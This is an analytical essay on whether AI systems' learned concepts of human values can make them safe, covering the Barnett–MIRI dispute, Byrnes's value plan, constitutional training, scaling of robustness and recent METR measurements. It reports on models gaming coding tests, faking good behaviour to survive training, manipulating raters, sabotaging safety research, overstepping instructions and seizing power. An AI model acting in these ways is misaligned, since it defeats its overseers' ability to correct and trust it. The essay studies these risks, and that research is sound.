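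He had evidence that MIRI once thought this difficult. Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, Soares also used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because the instruction left out other things Mickey cared about. In Yudkowsky's story of the burning building, the wish lacked the judgements of an ordinary person, not those of an ideal one.

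Yudkowsky, Soares and their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger replied that understanding had never been the hard part. Yudkowsky said he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. The hard part was getting a concept into the system's preferences, not just its predictions. Soares pointed to the summary of *The Value Learning Problem*, which says that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. On their account, the cauldron story was about how hard it is to define a goal that a powerful system can maximize to complete even a small task without serious side effects.

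Part of the dispute was about MIRI's past views, and both sides have a case. MIRI did treat value identification as a problem in its own right, as Barnett says. But Soares estimated that choosing something worth optimizing for was less than 20% of the whole problem, so progress on it would not have changed his overall view much. Defenders of Barnett pointed out that remarks about superintelligence don't settle what MIRI expected from weaker systems. One MIRI researcher conceded that they hadn't foreseen AI becoming so good at language before it matched people at science in general.

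The more useful question is what a function like GPT-4 is good for. If value is complex, then human values V have a large Kolmogorov complexity K(V). But if developers already have a language model M, what they need to supply is only

K(V | M)

which is the length of the shortest program that outputs V when it can consult M. That might be very short, since a line of code can tell a system to ask the model what is good.

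One reply was that a line of code can also tell a system to call a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others objected that a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model could examine every step of a plan. That is true, but checking every step this way makes the system more dependent on the model's ratings. If the system searches for plans that the model rates highly, those ratings become a proxy, like Gao and colleagues' reward models, and a hard enough search will find plans that the model rates highly by mistake.

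Soares similarly objected that knowing whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre doesn't single out a concept that is still worth pursuing when something far more intelligent than a person optimizes for it. Barnett answered that this demands more than human-level moral judgement, which was a higher standard than the early essays had implied. He asked for a prediction of something people could do that models still couldn't do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect such a model to come up with alignment researchers' later indirect proposals, such as having a machine work out what people would want if they thought about it more carefully. He said this would only loosely test the ability in dispute.

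### Whether low impact is in the training data

Yudkowsky also doesn't think a sensible plan would have a superintelligence act on a model's picture of human morality. He would prefer to give it goals such as corrigibility, low impact or "soft optimization", which means not searching too hard. But he thinks the training data lacks these concepts, because they aren't part of everyday life and people don't have those values. If he is right, a language model's success with ordinary goodness is little evidence that it could learn the safer concepts.

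A commenter replied that people do talk about such things, and that corrigibility is an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. Everyday versions of low impact are common in human writing. House-sitters promise to leave everything as they found it, hikers carry their rubbish home, and locum doctors try not to change a patient's long-term treatment without a good reason. A model could learn a lot from these examples about how to clean a disk.

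Human writing has few examples of what low impact means for an agent that could redesign an economy. Nobody needs to tell a house-sitter not to take control of the neighbours' bank accounts to fund her work, because she has very little power over the neighbours. A model would have to extend the concept from people with little power to machines with a lot of it.

### Reported values and idealized values

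Some of the disagreement arose because people used "human values" in two senses. Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value or what they would do. MIRI's researchers often meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought much longer. GPT-4 can describe the values people report, as can a random person. Idealized values may depend on arguments nobody has thought of yet, which could be as hard to discover as new science.

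Suppose someone had trained a model on everything people had written by 1700. It would have learned that many respected writers accepted slavery, and it might have rated a plan that involved slaves highly without being wrong about the values people reported. Most people now think those writers would have changed their minds if they had reflected well enough, but the model would have had few texts to learn that from. Current models may be in the same position with practices that people will one day condemn.

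How much this matters depends on the task. An agent that cleans up disks needs only ordinary views about files such as wedding videos and tax receipts. Barnett made a similar point about MIRI's strategy of building a limited AI for particular tasks before any AI that would run the world by itself. The limited AI needs only enough of human values to finish its task without bad side effects, though MIRI had described even that as difficult around 2015. GPT-4 was real progress by that standard.

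A system with permanent control over the future would need much more, and telling it to pursue whatever it predicts people would endorse on reflection might not help. Soares warned that small flaws in the system's model of how people reflect could compound into large differences in what it pursues. One commenter doubted that idealized values are well defined, since people who start from different traditions might reflect for centuries without agreeing. If so, no amount of training data will reveal the right answer, and it is better not to build a system that needs one.

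### Why a system might know and not care

MIRI's researchers also argued that goals would be harder to get right than beliefs, because reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. A system with a faulty way of reasoning about people will probably also make mistakes about economics or biology, so training that improves its predictions in general should fix the fault. But a system that doesn't value human welfare needn't make worse predictions about anything, so nothing outside its training would push it towards the right goal.

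A commenter replied that training can penalize bad conduct as much as false beliefs if half of a model's training examples reward decent behaviour. The corrections also become finer as training goes on. For example, a model that learns never to lie will later be penalized for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding.

People on MIRI's side replied that training rewards behaviour, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. Suppose that developers want a system to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe, but it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi. If it believes that making diamonds for now is the best way to do this, because its makers reward it for diamonds, it will score as well as a system with the intended goal, and training will not correct it. The argument requires a system that can plan around its own training, so it applies more to future systems than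 it did to GPT-4.

Barnett returned to the dispute in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two co-founders of his company, Mechanize. The paper criticizes a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems trained with current methods will have alien goals. The book draws an analogy with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think training is more like upbringing, because gradient descent adjusts every number in the network directly, whereas evolution can adjust only genes, which contain nothing of what a person learns in life. If a child grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest, one can predict fairly reliably that the child will think so too.

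They also argue that the book's examples of AI misbehaviour are things humans do too. One example is a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", but many humans have also been antisemites. They compare the theory that AIs have hidden alien motives to the theory that a colleague who brings in biscuits is planning to poison the office. It is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

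This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats every friendly answer as irrelevant, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. A reader of the essay pointed out that a person who became superintelligent could also be very dangerous, because people have different preferences, many of them selfish. An AI with recognizably human motives might have the wrong ones. The comparison with the colleague is also imperfect, because nobody trained the colleague by rewarding thousands of displays of generosity.

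### Giving value to a concept directly

If a system already represents goodness, developers might be able to make it care about that representation directly. In 2023, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes described a way to do this in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, for a future AI that learns the way the human brain does. On Byrnes's account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a value, which determines whether the person finds that thought appealing.

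He asks the reader to imagine that the person they most admire declares the moon to be awesome, and that this makes a huge impression. They might then spend more time looking at the moon, collect moon-themed cards and oppose a villain who planned to blow it up. Nobody would have to teach them these things separately, because each thought has "the moon" as a part. In a simple version of the model, the value of a thought is a weighted sum over the concepts in it:

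value of thought = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ is how strongly the thought involves concept i, and vᵢ is the value attached to that concept.

An AI that has seen a lot of human language will have learned the concept "human flourishing". Byrnes proposes finding the pattern of activity that encodes this concept, giving that pattern a very high value, and perhaps setting the value of everything else to zero. The AI should then like plans that involve people flourishing and dislike plans that would end that flourishing.

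Byrnes doesn't claim to know whether this would lead to a good future, and he raises most of the objections himself. Developers who look for whatever pattern is active when someone in a video says "human flourishing" could mistakenly pick out the concept of a person saying those words. Suppose a plan to fund vaccines activates the chosen pattern at a strength of 0.6, while a plan to film a billion people reciting the phrase activates it at 0.9. If that pattern is given a value of 100 and everything else zero, the recital scores 90 and the vaccines 60. Byrnes would want researchers to study when the pattern is active and what it connects to before making the change.

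He is less worried that the AI would fool itself into believing that everyone was flourishing. It would judge that plan by its current values, which require people to actually flourish. Similarly, someone who loves the moon wouldn't want to be tricked into confusing it with a paper circle on the ceiling. A commenter replied that this protects only people who already know what the moon is. Someone who can't tell a real smile from a forced one may sincerely care about happiness but end up protecting forced smiles.

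The plan could also fail later. To be competent, the AI would need to value useful steps such as charging its battery, and it might start pursuing these for their own sake. It might try to stop people from changing themselves, because "transhuman flourishing" is not quite the same concept as "human flourishing". And as it learned more, the associations that make up "human flourishing" might no longer go together. The AI would then have to decide which of them it cared about, and under this plan its makers couldn't control that decision.

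Byrnes considered making "I am being helpful and accepting correction" the valued concept instead. To find the right pattern, developers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, but its behaviour might look the same if it were only pretending. "Human flourishing" is easier to find because the AI can learn it by watching people. *My AGI safety research* (2025) still listed the plan as one of "two sketchy plans". The other is to work out how human social instincts operate and build something like them into the AI's rewards.

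### Training on a written constitution

Developers of language models use a less direct method. They describe the character they want in words and train the model to fit the description, which Anthropic calls a constitution. In an early version, a model compared two possible responses and picked the one that better fitted a written principle, such as being "as harmless and ethical as possible". Those choices then served as rewards for further training. The method relies on the model having already learned the concept "ethical", because the principle doesn't define it.

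*Constitutional AI Alignment* presents this as an answer to Yudkowsky's story of the burning building. A model trained on trillions of words already contains many versions of human morality, so a short text can point to one without spelling it out. The essay says even a single sentence worked surprisingly well. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is about 22,000 words long and explains the reasons for many of its rules. A model that understands why a rule exists may apply it better in cases its writers didn't foresee.

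*Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude also uses the constitution to write training data for later versions, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The essay also describes Open Character Training, in which researchers defined a personality through first-person statements, such as one about putting humanity's good before the model's own interests. The trained models showed that personality by default and were hard to divert from it.

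This is close to the function Barnett had in mind, since the model's own moral judgement determines what training rewards. Faults in that judgement therefore affect training too. If a model is biased towards answering "no" and towards inaction, its rankings will reward responses with the same bias, and the next model may be more biased still. Developers can correct a bias they know about, but they can't expect the constitution to reveal it, because the biased model is the one interpreting the constitution.

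*Constitutional AI Alignment* raises a different concern, that a capable model will eventually meet a case in which two parts of its constitution conflict and will have some freedom to choose between them. The essay's example is the constitution's discussion of whether Claude has moral status, which the essay says depends on a disputed philosophical theory. A model that came to reject the theory might also reject the conclusions that rest on it.

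A longer text may reduce the room for misunderstanding but can't eliminate it. The reasons and examples in 22,000 words help single out one of the many versions of "ethical" that a model has learned, but not when every reading of the text gives the same answer until the model is much more powerful.

### Whether early concepts shape motives

Wentworth doubted that training would make a system act on its representation of human values. Carlsmith is more hopeful. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he argues that because models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean so early, those concepts are more likely to shape their motives. When post-training begins to reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty that training can draw on. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't make people care about spreading their genes as such, because nobody had that concept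 until recently.

Carlsmith's essay offers some further evidence. Researchers who look inside models often find understandable representations, although they are also more likely to notice and report those. Fairly simple training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. Carlsmith complains that pessimists count each strange failure as evidence for their view but ignore the many cases where models behave well. He adds that the worst behaviour so far has mostly served recognizable goals, such as finishing a task or staying in operation.

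He still finds it quite plausible that the motives of current models would look alien if people understood them properly. Some of the private reasoning models produced in deception tests gave him a creepy impression of a strange mind. He also accepts that a slightly wrong goal could lead to a worthless world if a superintelligence optimized for it hard enough.

His main reply is that developers should avoid building systems with goals of that kind and instead build ones that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as deceiving their operators or taking control of computers without permission. He thinks motives for rejecting actions can tolerate more error than goals for the whole future. An image classifier is useful even though it makes some mistakes no person would make, because it only has to be right in enough of the cases it meets. Similarly, an AI's reluctance to seize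 power could be somewhat alien and still hold whenever the AI gets the chance.

This lowers the standard the concept has to meet, but the standard is still demanding. An AI that looks for ways around its own reluctance can find an option that the reluctance doesn't cover but that achieves nearly the same thing. Carlsmith concedes this, and says that alien motives would also make it harder for people to predict where the reluctance ends. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people, although he is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work. Agents have overstepped limits in their instructions while pursuing ordinary tasks, which suggests that this reluctance isn't yet reliable even in small matters.

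### Emergent misalignment

Some of the best evidence that concepts of good and bad influence behaviour comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The examples didn't mention ethics. When the researchers asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave users dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did.

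The researchers trained another model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly worse, so the code itself had not caused the change in the first model. The behaviour implied different things about the assistant, which was harming its user in the first case and helping a teacher in the second. To react so differently, the model must have represented something like the distinction between harmful and harmless intent.

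The effect also seems to have a fairly simple form inside models. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in the internal activity of one misaligned model. Removing this direction from other models greatly reduced their misbehaviour, even when different training data had misaligned them. OpenAI researchers reported a similar result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where a feature they called a "toxic persona" best predicted the misbehaviour. They also restored good behaviour by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

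These results suggest that language models have a general representation of good and bad conduct, and that training can easily shift a model toward either. This is encouraging for plans like Byrnes's, since it seems possible to find a broad moral concept and change its influence on behaviour. The results also weaken the claim that training never shifts a model's values together. If a model that learns to write treacherous code also gives worse medical advice, then rewarding decency in some areas may improve its conduct in others.

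The ease of instilling this motive is also a danger. The 6,000 examples were a tiny amount of training compared with what the model had already received, so a careless company or an unlucky set of rewards can remove the motive with similarly little training.

It is also unclear how closely the representation matches goodness. A "toxic persona" may be a stock villain from fiction and internet forums, and a model could avoid acting like that villain while doing kinds of harm that are unfamiliar from stories. Almost anyone would recognize the bad answers to Betley and colleagues' questions as bad, so those questions couldn't show whether the opposite end of the scale is "good", "looks good to a typical reader" or "behaves like a polite assistant".

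Later work suggests that how a model classifies its own behaviour determines how far a change in that behaviour spreads to others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks by fooling the automatic tests. The models also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said this cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

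## Whether concept learning finishes before dangerous capability

If a few thousand training examples can change how a model behaves, people can tolerate this as long as they can retrain the model. Concepts such as goodness and low impact need to be robust by the time a system could stop people from retraining it.

Let C₁ be the amount of training compute at which a system first represents a concept, C₂ the amount at which the concept becomes robust, and D the amount at which a system could disempower humans. Language models already have usable versions of everyday moral concepts, and humans are still in charge, so C₁ is less than D for at least those versions. Safety requires the stronger condition that C₂ is less than D.

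C₂ is not really a fixed amount, because a concept that stays accurate when an agent compares 1,000 plans may fail when it compares a billion. Let s(C) be the strength of the search that a system trained with compute C can carry out, and r(C) the strongest search that its concept survives. The hopeful view needs

r(C) > s(C)

at C = D and at every larger amount that developers go on to use. A concept could improve with every new model and still lose ground if search improved faster.

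The deadline may also come before D. A system too weak to take control might still be able to hide its goals from the people training it, and their corrections would then stop working properly.

### What deep learning changed

In an online argument about the history of the debate, one participant said that before deep learning, it was much less obvious that an AI could learn an accurate model of human values before it killed everyone. The participant was thinking of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI near the top of the human range of intelligence rewrites its own code and becomes superintelligent, perhaps within a day. A superintelligence would certainly understand people, but its builders would have had to give it a goal earlier, using whatever concepts it had learned when it was much weaker.

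An opponent replied, as MIRI's researchers do, that the difficulty had always been getting an AI to care. The opponent conceded that by 2022 AI systems were surprisingly good at fuzzy human concepts though still incompetent at many other tasks, but doubted that a system would understand goodness almost completely while people could still reshape its goals. On this view C₁ depends on which concept of goodness one means, because AI systems learned the everyday concept early but might learn the idealized one only after D, or never.

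A commenter on Barnett's argument about GPT-4 agreed that a safe tool can now put human values into a usable form reasonably well, which nobody in 2007 knew would be possible. But the commenter added that this deals with only about half of one of the 43 problems listed in *AGI Ruin*, and that each of the remaining problems is enough to kill everyone.

### Whether early learning lasts

The order of training is another reason for optimism, because models are pretrained before they are trained to act. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* uses this order to argue that concepts learned so early are more likely to shape a model's motives. One reader objected that "early" means little at the scale of pretraining. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which would take a person tens of thousands of years to read. That is more than enough text for a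 model to learn a much easier concept first and then switch to one that predicts slightly better.

A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose the better concept lowers the penalty by only a thousandth of a point, on the one token in 10,000 where the concept matters. Over 15.6 trillion tokens, this adds up to about 1.6 million points. An ideal Bayesian learner would need a difference of only seven points to favour the better concept by 1,000 to 1.

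This is a good objection to any argument that depends on what a model learns early in pretraining. It is weaker against the argument that pretraining comes before post-training. The second concept replaces the first only if it predicts human writing better, so it should match what writers mean at least as closely, and post-training still starts from whichever concept the model has when pretraining ends.

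The objection is more worrying when applied to post-training. Suppose a model starts out trying to be helpful, but trying to look helpful earns slightly more reward. Very long post-training might replace the original goal, even if a short run might leave it in place. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introduction to alignment, Simon Skade suggests that starting from human reasoning is probably a large part of why current language models are mostly nice, but that this may matter less the longer developers train with rewards. Another commenter expects a new kind of AI that doesn't learn by imitating human data, and C₁ would have to be measured again for it.

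Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If AIs are trained on human data*, on their book's website, that such training makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts but doesn't help much. They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typing errors. The monkeys become astronomically more likely to succeed but still have no realistic chance. The comparison assumes that training on human data also leaves the chance of success tiny. But pretraining gives a model a strong bias towards human concepts, while monkeys have no bias towards English. Nobody knows how much that bias helps make the model care about those concepts.

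### The distributional leap

Developers have to train and test a system in a domain where mistakes are survivable, then rely on it in a domain where it could take over. Skade calls this shift the distributional leap. Nobody can test the system's safety in the second domain, because a failure there would disempower humanity.

Yudkowsky made the same argument to the alignment researcher Rohin Shah in a late 2021 discussion, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah imagined a system that learns to answer tweets and emails from users' ratings and isn't yet clever enough to manipulate its readers. Yudkowsky accepted that people could label such "weak-safe" cases fairly well. But he argued that a system powerful enough to protect the world would have to do something like design molecular machines, which is nothing like answering email. Developers couldn't train it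 by having it build a billion such machines and giving low ratings to the ones that wiped out humanity, because nobody would survive the first lethal one to rate it.

Skade shows how a concept could pass every early test and fail later. He describes a simplified chatbot in which one component, the critic, learns to predict from the system's thoughts how much reward a reply will get. The critic might come to favour replies that match what the system believes, which would be honesty, or replies that match what the user believes. The second rule is about as simple and predicts reward better, because users reward what they think is true. The two rules differ when the system knows something the user doesn't, which happens more often as the system becomes more capable. These cases could separate honesty from flattery, but users become less able to judge them as they become more common. Skade cautions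 that his critic starts learning from scratch, unlike a language model.

Yudkowsky accepts that some abilities carry over to unfamiliar situations, since humans evolved on the savannah and now work in space. He expects an AI's skill at planning to carry over too, but not its corrigibility. In the same discussion, Soares argues that this is because ways of thinking that work in many fields are implicit in every problem a system solves, so training teaches them constantly. He says the values people want it to pursue are not implicit in those problems and have no simple boundary. Shah replied that a lot of human values are implicit in the text of the internet, and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from values either. His reply is stronger for goodness than for corrigibility, because Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility conflicts with coherent planning of any kind.

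Others have objected to the idea of a single leap. One commenter called it a false choice between training in safe conditions and training in dangerous ones, because developers can keep improving safety as capability grows and try to stay ahead of it. The statistical limit on errors under distribution shift gives this view some support. If the best detector could distinguish a new model's cases from the previous model's with only 51% accuracy, a concept's error rate could rise by at most two percentage points. Twenty such steps without new labels could add up to 40 points, but people who collected reliable labels after every step could correct the errors before they accumulated.

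Some increase in capability still has to be the first that makes failure fatal. If capability grows smoothly, that increase can be small. Shah expects AI systems' rules of thumb to become gradually less shallow until they amount to powerful planning, and thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change in kind. A sudden change would make the last successful test a poor guide to what comes next.

Small steps also don't help if the system is only pretending to behave well. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues that getting an AI to follow instructions on dangerous inputs becomes much easier if developers can get it to follow them on safe inputs and can stop it from faking good behaviour. He describes several ways to prevent this faking but thinks they could easily fail.

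### Raising the level at which failure is fatal

In 2021, Shah argued that there was reason for optimism even without solving the whole problem, because many partial methods raise the level of intelligence at which a failure would cause extinction. For example, a system that only proposes plans for people to carry out can cause a catastrophe only if its plan is too complicated for them to foresee the results. Such methods increase D, as defined above. Shah thought they might increase it enough for people to carry out what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, a use of AI that stops anyone else from destroying the world with a more careless system.

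Yudkowsky replied that asking for safely weak systems to do world-saving tasks is like asking for "nonwet water". He thinks AI that does better alignment research is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful. Having people carry out the AI's plans would make little difference, in his view, because plans that could save the world could also end it. If the plans were too weak for that, the AI would not change the strategic situation.

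He also complained that optimists stay vague, which lets people picture "an AI that helps people" producing recipes for molecular machines when asked whether it is powerful, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked whether it is safe. Shah gave specific examples, such as an AI that inspects another network and labels its internal representations in terms people understand, or rewrites the network as readable code. An AI could also search for inputs that would make the other system behave badly, and developers could train on those.

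Yudkowsky answered that this had always been the plan and that he didn't expect it to be enough. He argued that better tools for seeing inside a system would give developers stronger evidence that it was planning to kill people, but they wouldn't know how to make it stop. Meanwhile, powerful AI would keep getting easier for others to build. Shah pointed out that training on bad inputs does change the system. The disagreement is then about whether such training fixes the underlying goal or only the behaviour that developers have found.

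Shah suspected that the disagreement was mainly about what people can learn from weaker systems. He agreed that a failure with the first uncontrollable superintelligence would be fatal, but mostly disagreed that experiments on controllable systems reveal almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky accepted that early failures reveal something, but compared them to the Dartmouth project of the 1950s, whose researchers hoped to make great progress towards AI in a summer. Their failure taught them that the problem was harder than they had thought, but not how to solve it two years later.

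Shah also worried that Yudkowsky assumed the worst wherever nobody could prove safety. Yudkowsky replied that unpleasant surprises are more common than pleasant ones when engineers handle powerful forces. When a rocket designer is wrong about a rocket, for example, it rarely turns out to be sturdier than expected. This is a good reason to distrust an untested design, but a weaker reason to expect failure after years of tests on similar, less powerful systems. Rocket engineers also rely on such tests.

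In a later addition, Yudkowsky gave two reasons why a capable system would have the wrong goal. One is the analogy with evolution. The other is that even a system that learned perfectly what produces human ratings, mistakes included, would correctly conclude that manipulating the raters leads to higher scores. If the concept comes only from such ratings, more compute brings the system closer to the wrong target and C₂ never arrives.

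Shah had proposed improving the ratings by having AI help the people who give them. In his simplest version, two copies of a model answer a question and argue, a person decides which was right, and training rewards the winner. The questions would begin with mathematics and end with what to do next to protect the world. Yudkowsky asked what would happen when each copy told its human that the other copy's plan was murderous. He did not believe at all that the scheme would get that far, partly because he doubted that language models would learn to do original science.

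The last point has held up poorly. Yudkowsky imagined that people would keep modifying successors of GPT-4 without getting them to reason in text well enough to design interesting new things, and that a descendant of the game-playing program MuZero would end the world in the meantime. He allowed that modest design changes might alter this, and today's models do train on much more than human ratings. Still, the leading systems of 2026 grew out of language models, which are more likely to represent human concepts than a system trained largely on games and robots. This makes it more likely that C₁ is below D, but no more likely that C₂ is.

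### Whether robustness grows with skill

Researchers describe the benefits of compute with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to its size, data or compute. Many have the form

error = a × C^−α

where the exponent α determines how fast errors fall. For the hopeful view, errors under attack and in unfamiliar cases would have to fall about as fast as a system's skills improve.

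*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested the robustness of models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models were trained to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. A program then added a short string of tokens to each text and kept changing the string to try to flip the model's classification. On film reviews, the main attack fooled the smallest model almost every time but a 12-billion-parameter model less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another less than a fiftieth of its size. Even the smallest model classified at least 98% of ordinary messages correctly, so accuracy on ordinary messages was a poor guide to robustness.

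Howe and colleagues also trained the models on successful attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to improve. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker's success rate rose, which suggests that r was growing more slowly than s. But the attacker's advantage shrank with model size, and could eventually disappear if that trend continues. The comparison with an AI's own planning is also imperfect, because an attacker searches only for mistakes, which a planner may not be trying to find.

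The evidence on reward models is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that larger ones were more robust to optimization. But *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared strong reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all from one family trained on 26 million preference pairs, and found that the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. Attacks that inserted sentences worked better as the models got larger.

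*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a more hopeful trend for image models. The attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line gives about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. However, this rate is an average over random distortions, masks and unusual pictures, so it is better evidence of robustness to distribution shift than to a determined search for inputs that fool the model.

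Some kinds of mistake shrink much faster than others as models grow. *FLUKE* (2025) altered maths problems and compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, failures caused by spelling changes fell from 10% to 2%, while those caused by negation fell only from 22% to 18%. If failure rates follow power laws in model size, these figures give exponents of about 0.41 and 0.05. Cutting errors tenfold would then take a model about 270 times as large for spelling changes and more than 10^19 times as large for negation. Three models are far too few to support this extrapolation, but the gap between the exponents is large. Judging what matters to someone is probably more like understanding negation than tolerating misspellings.

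### How much depends on the exponent

None of these studies provides an exponent for a concept such as goodness, so the following example uses assumed values. Suppose that a system's error rate for "things that matter to people" falls as compute to the power −0.3, and that developers increase training compute fivefold every year. A tenfold cut in errors then takes

10^(1/0.3) ≈ 2,150

times as much compute, or nearly five years of growth.

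The example tracks capability in the meantime with the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months. If that continued for the whole period, horizons would grow about 20,000-fold, from a week of work to about 400 years.

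| Assumed exponent | Extra compute for a tenfold cut in errors | Time needed | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 14 years | 8 trillion times |
| 0.3 | 2,150 times | 4.8 years | 20,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 2.9 years | 380 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | 1.4 years | 20 times |
| 1.3 | 5.9 times | 1.1 years | 10 times |

If the number of decisions in a task grows with its length, an exponent of 0.3 means an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision but 2,000 times as many per task. Mistakes per task fall only if the exponent is above about 1.3.

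Ordinary skill already roughly meets this standard. An agent can't complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate unless it makes far fewer serious mistakes per hour or gets much better at correcting them. The hopeful view is that judging what matters is another skill that improves along with the rest. The pessimistic view is that tests of long tasks penalize an agent for failing to finish but seldom for deleting something its owner wanted, so training improves its judgement about how to finish a task much faster than its judgement about what matters to the owner.

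The example leaves out that most mistakes about what matters are harmless, that people catch some of the others, and that a system that can detect its own uncertainty can ask. Better training methods or better data could also reduce errors without extra compute. And the regular doubling of horizons so far is not enough reason to expect them to grow 20,000-fold.

### What recent measurements cover

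The latest measurements show capability still rising quickly, at least on tasks with clear answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's estimates in November 2026 and warned that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of these tasks is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 20,000-fold growth in the example would be about 60,000-fold.

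AI seems to be improving more slowly at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares such forecasts with data OpenAI released on its own use of AI. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models completed with 80% success inside the company grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes the gap to automatically marked tests, which favour neater tasks than researchers face in practice. If he is right, D may be further off than the horizons suggest.

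Newsroom America reports that METR recently asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Weighing an argument is much closer to judging goodness than writing code is, so these results also fit the worry that checkable skills are improving faster than judgement. They are somewhat reassuring too, because a system would probably need good judgement to outmanoeuvre all of humanity.

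In a separate investigation, METR measured how much AI is speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

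This finding could make the assumed race look worse. If time horizons doubled twice as fast while compute grew as before, time horizons would grow about 400-million-fold, rather than 20,000-fold, in the time it took to cut errors tenfold. But the same assistance could speed up safety research. The finding also bears on the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky, because AI has apparently helped a great deal with research before becoming able to take over. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, although it found that they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So AI can be useful for research without posing a high risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky could reply that improving benchmark scores is very different from the alignment research needed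 to make a superintelligence safe.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the work.

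None of these measurements gives a value for D or r. Time horizons measure how much work a model can do, and the acceleration estimate measures how fast that is changing. The hacking incidents of 2026 proved that agents can break into real systems, but we can't tell from them how much more a system would need to disempower humans. To estimate r, researchers could have a model judge which plans are good, have it search harder and harder for plans it rates highly, and record when people start to disagree with its ratings. Repeating this with models of different sizes would show whether r keeps up with s. The method works only while people can judge the plans, so it would fail at about the point where the answer matters most.

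### Slowing development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and US President Donald Trump opposed it.

If compute alone determined both C₂ and D, a slowdown would delay them without changing their order. A slowdown would help if robustness also depends on work that takes people time, such as labelling difficult cases, testing each new model and finding better methods. For example, if systems become dangerous at ten times today's training compute, people would have about 17 months for this work if compute grows fivefold a year, and about 40 months if it doubles each year.

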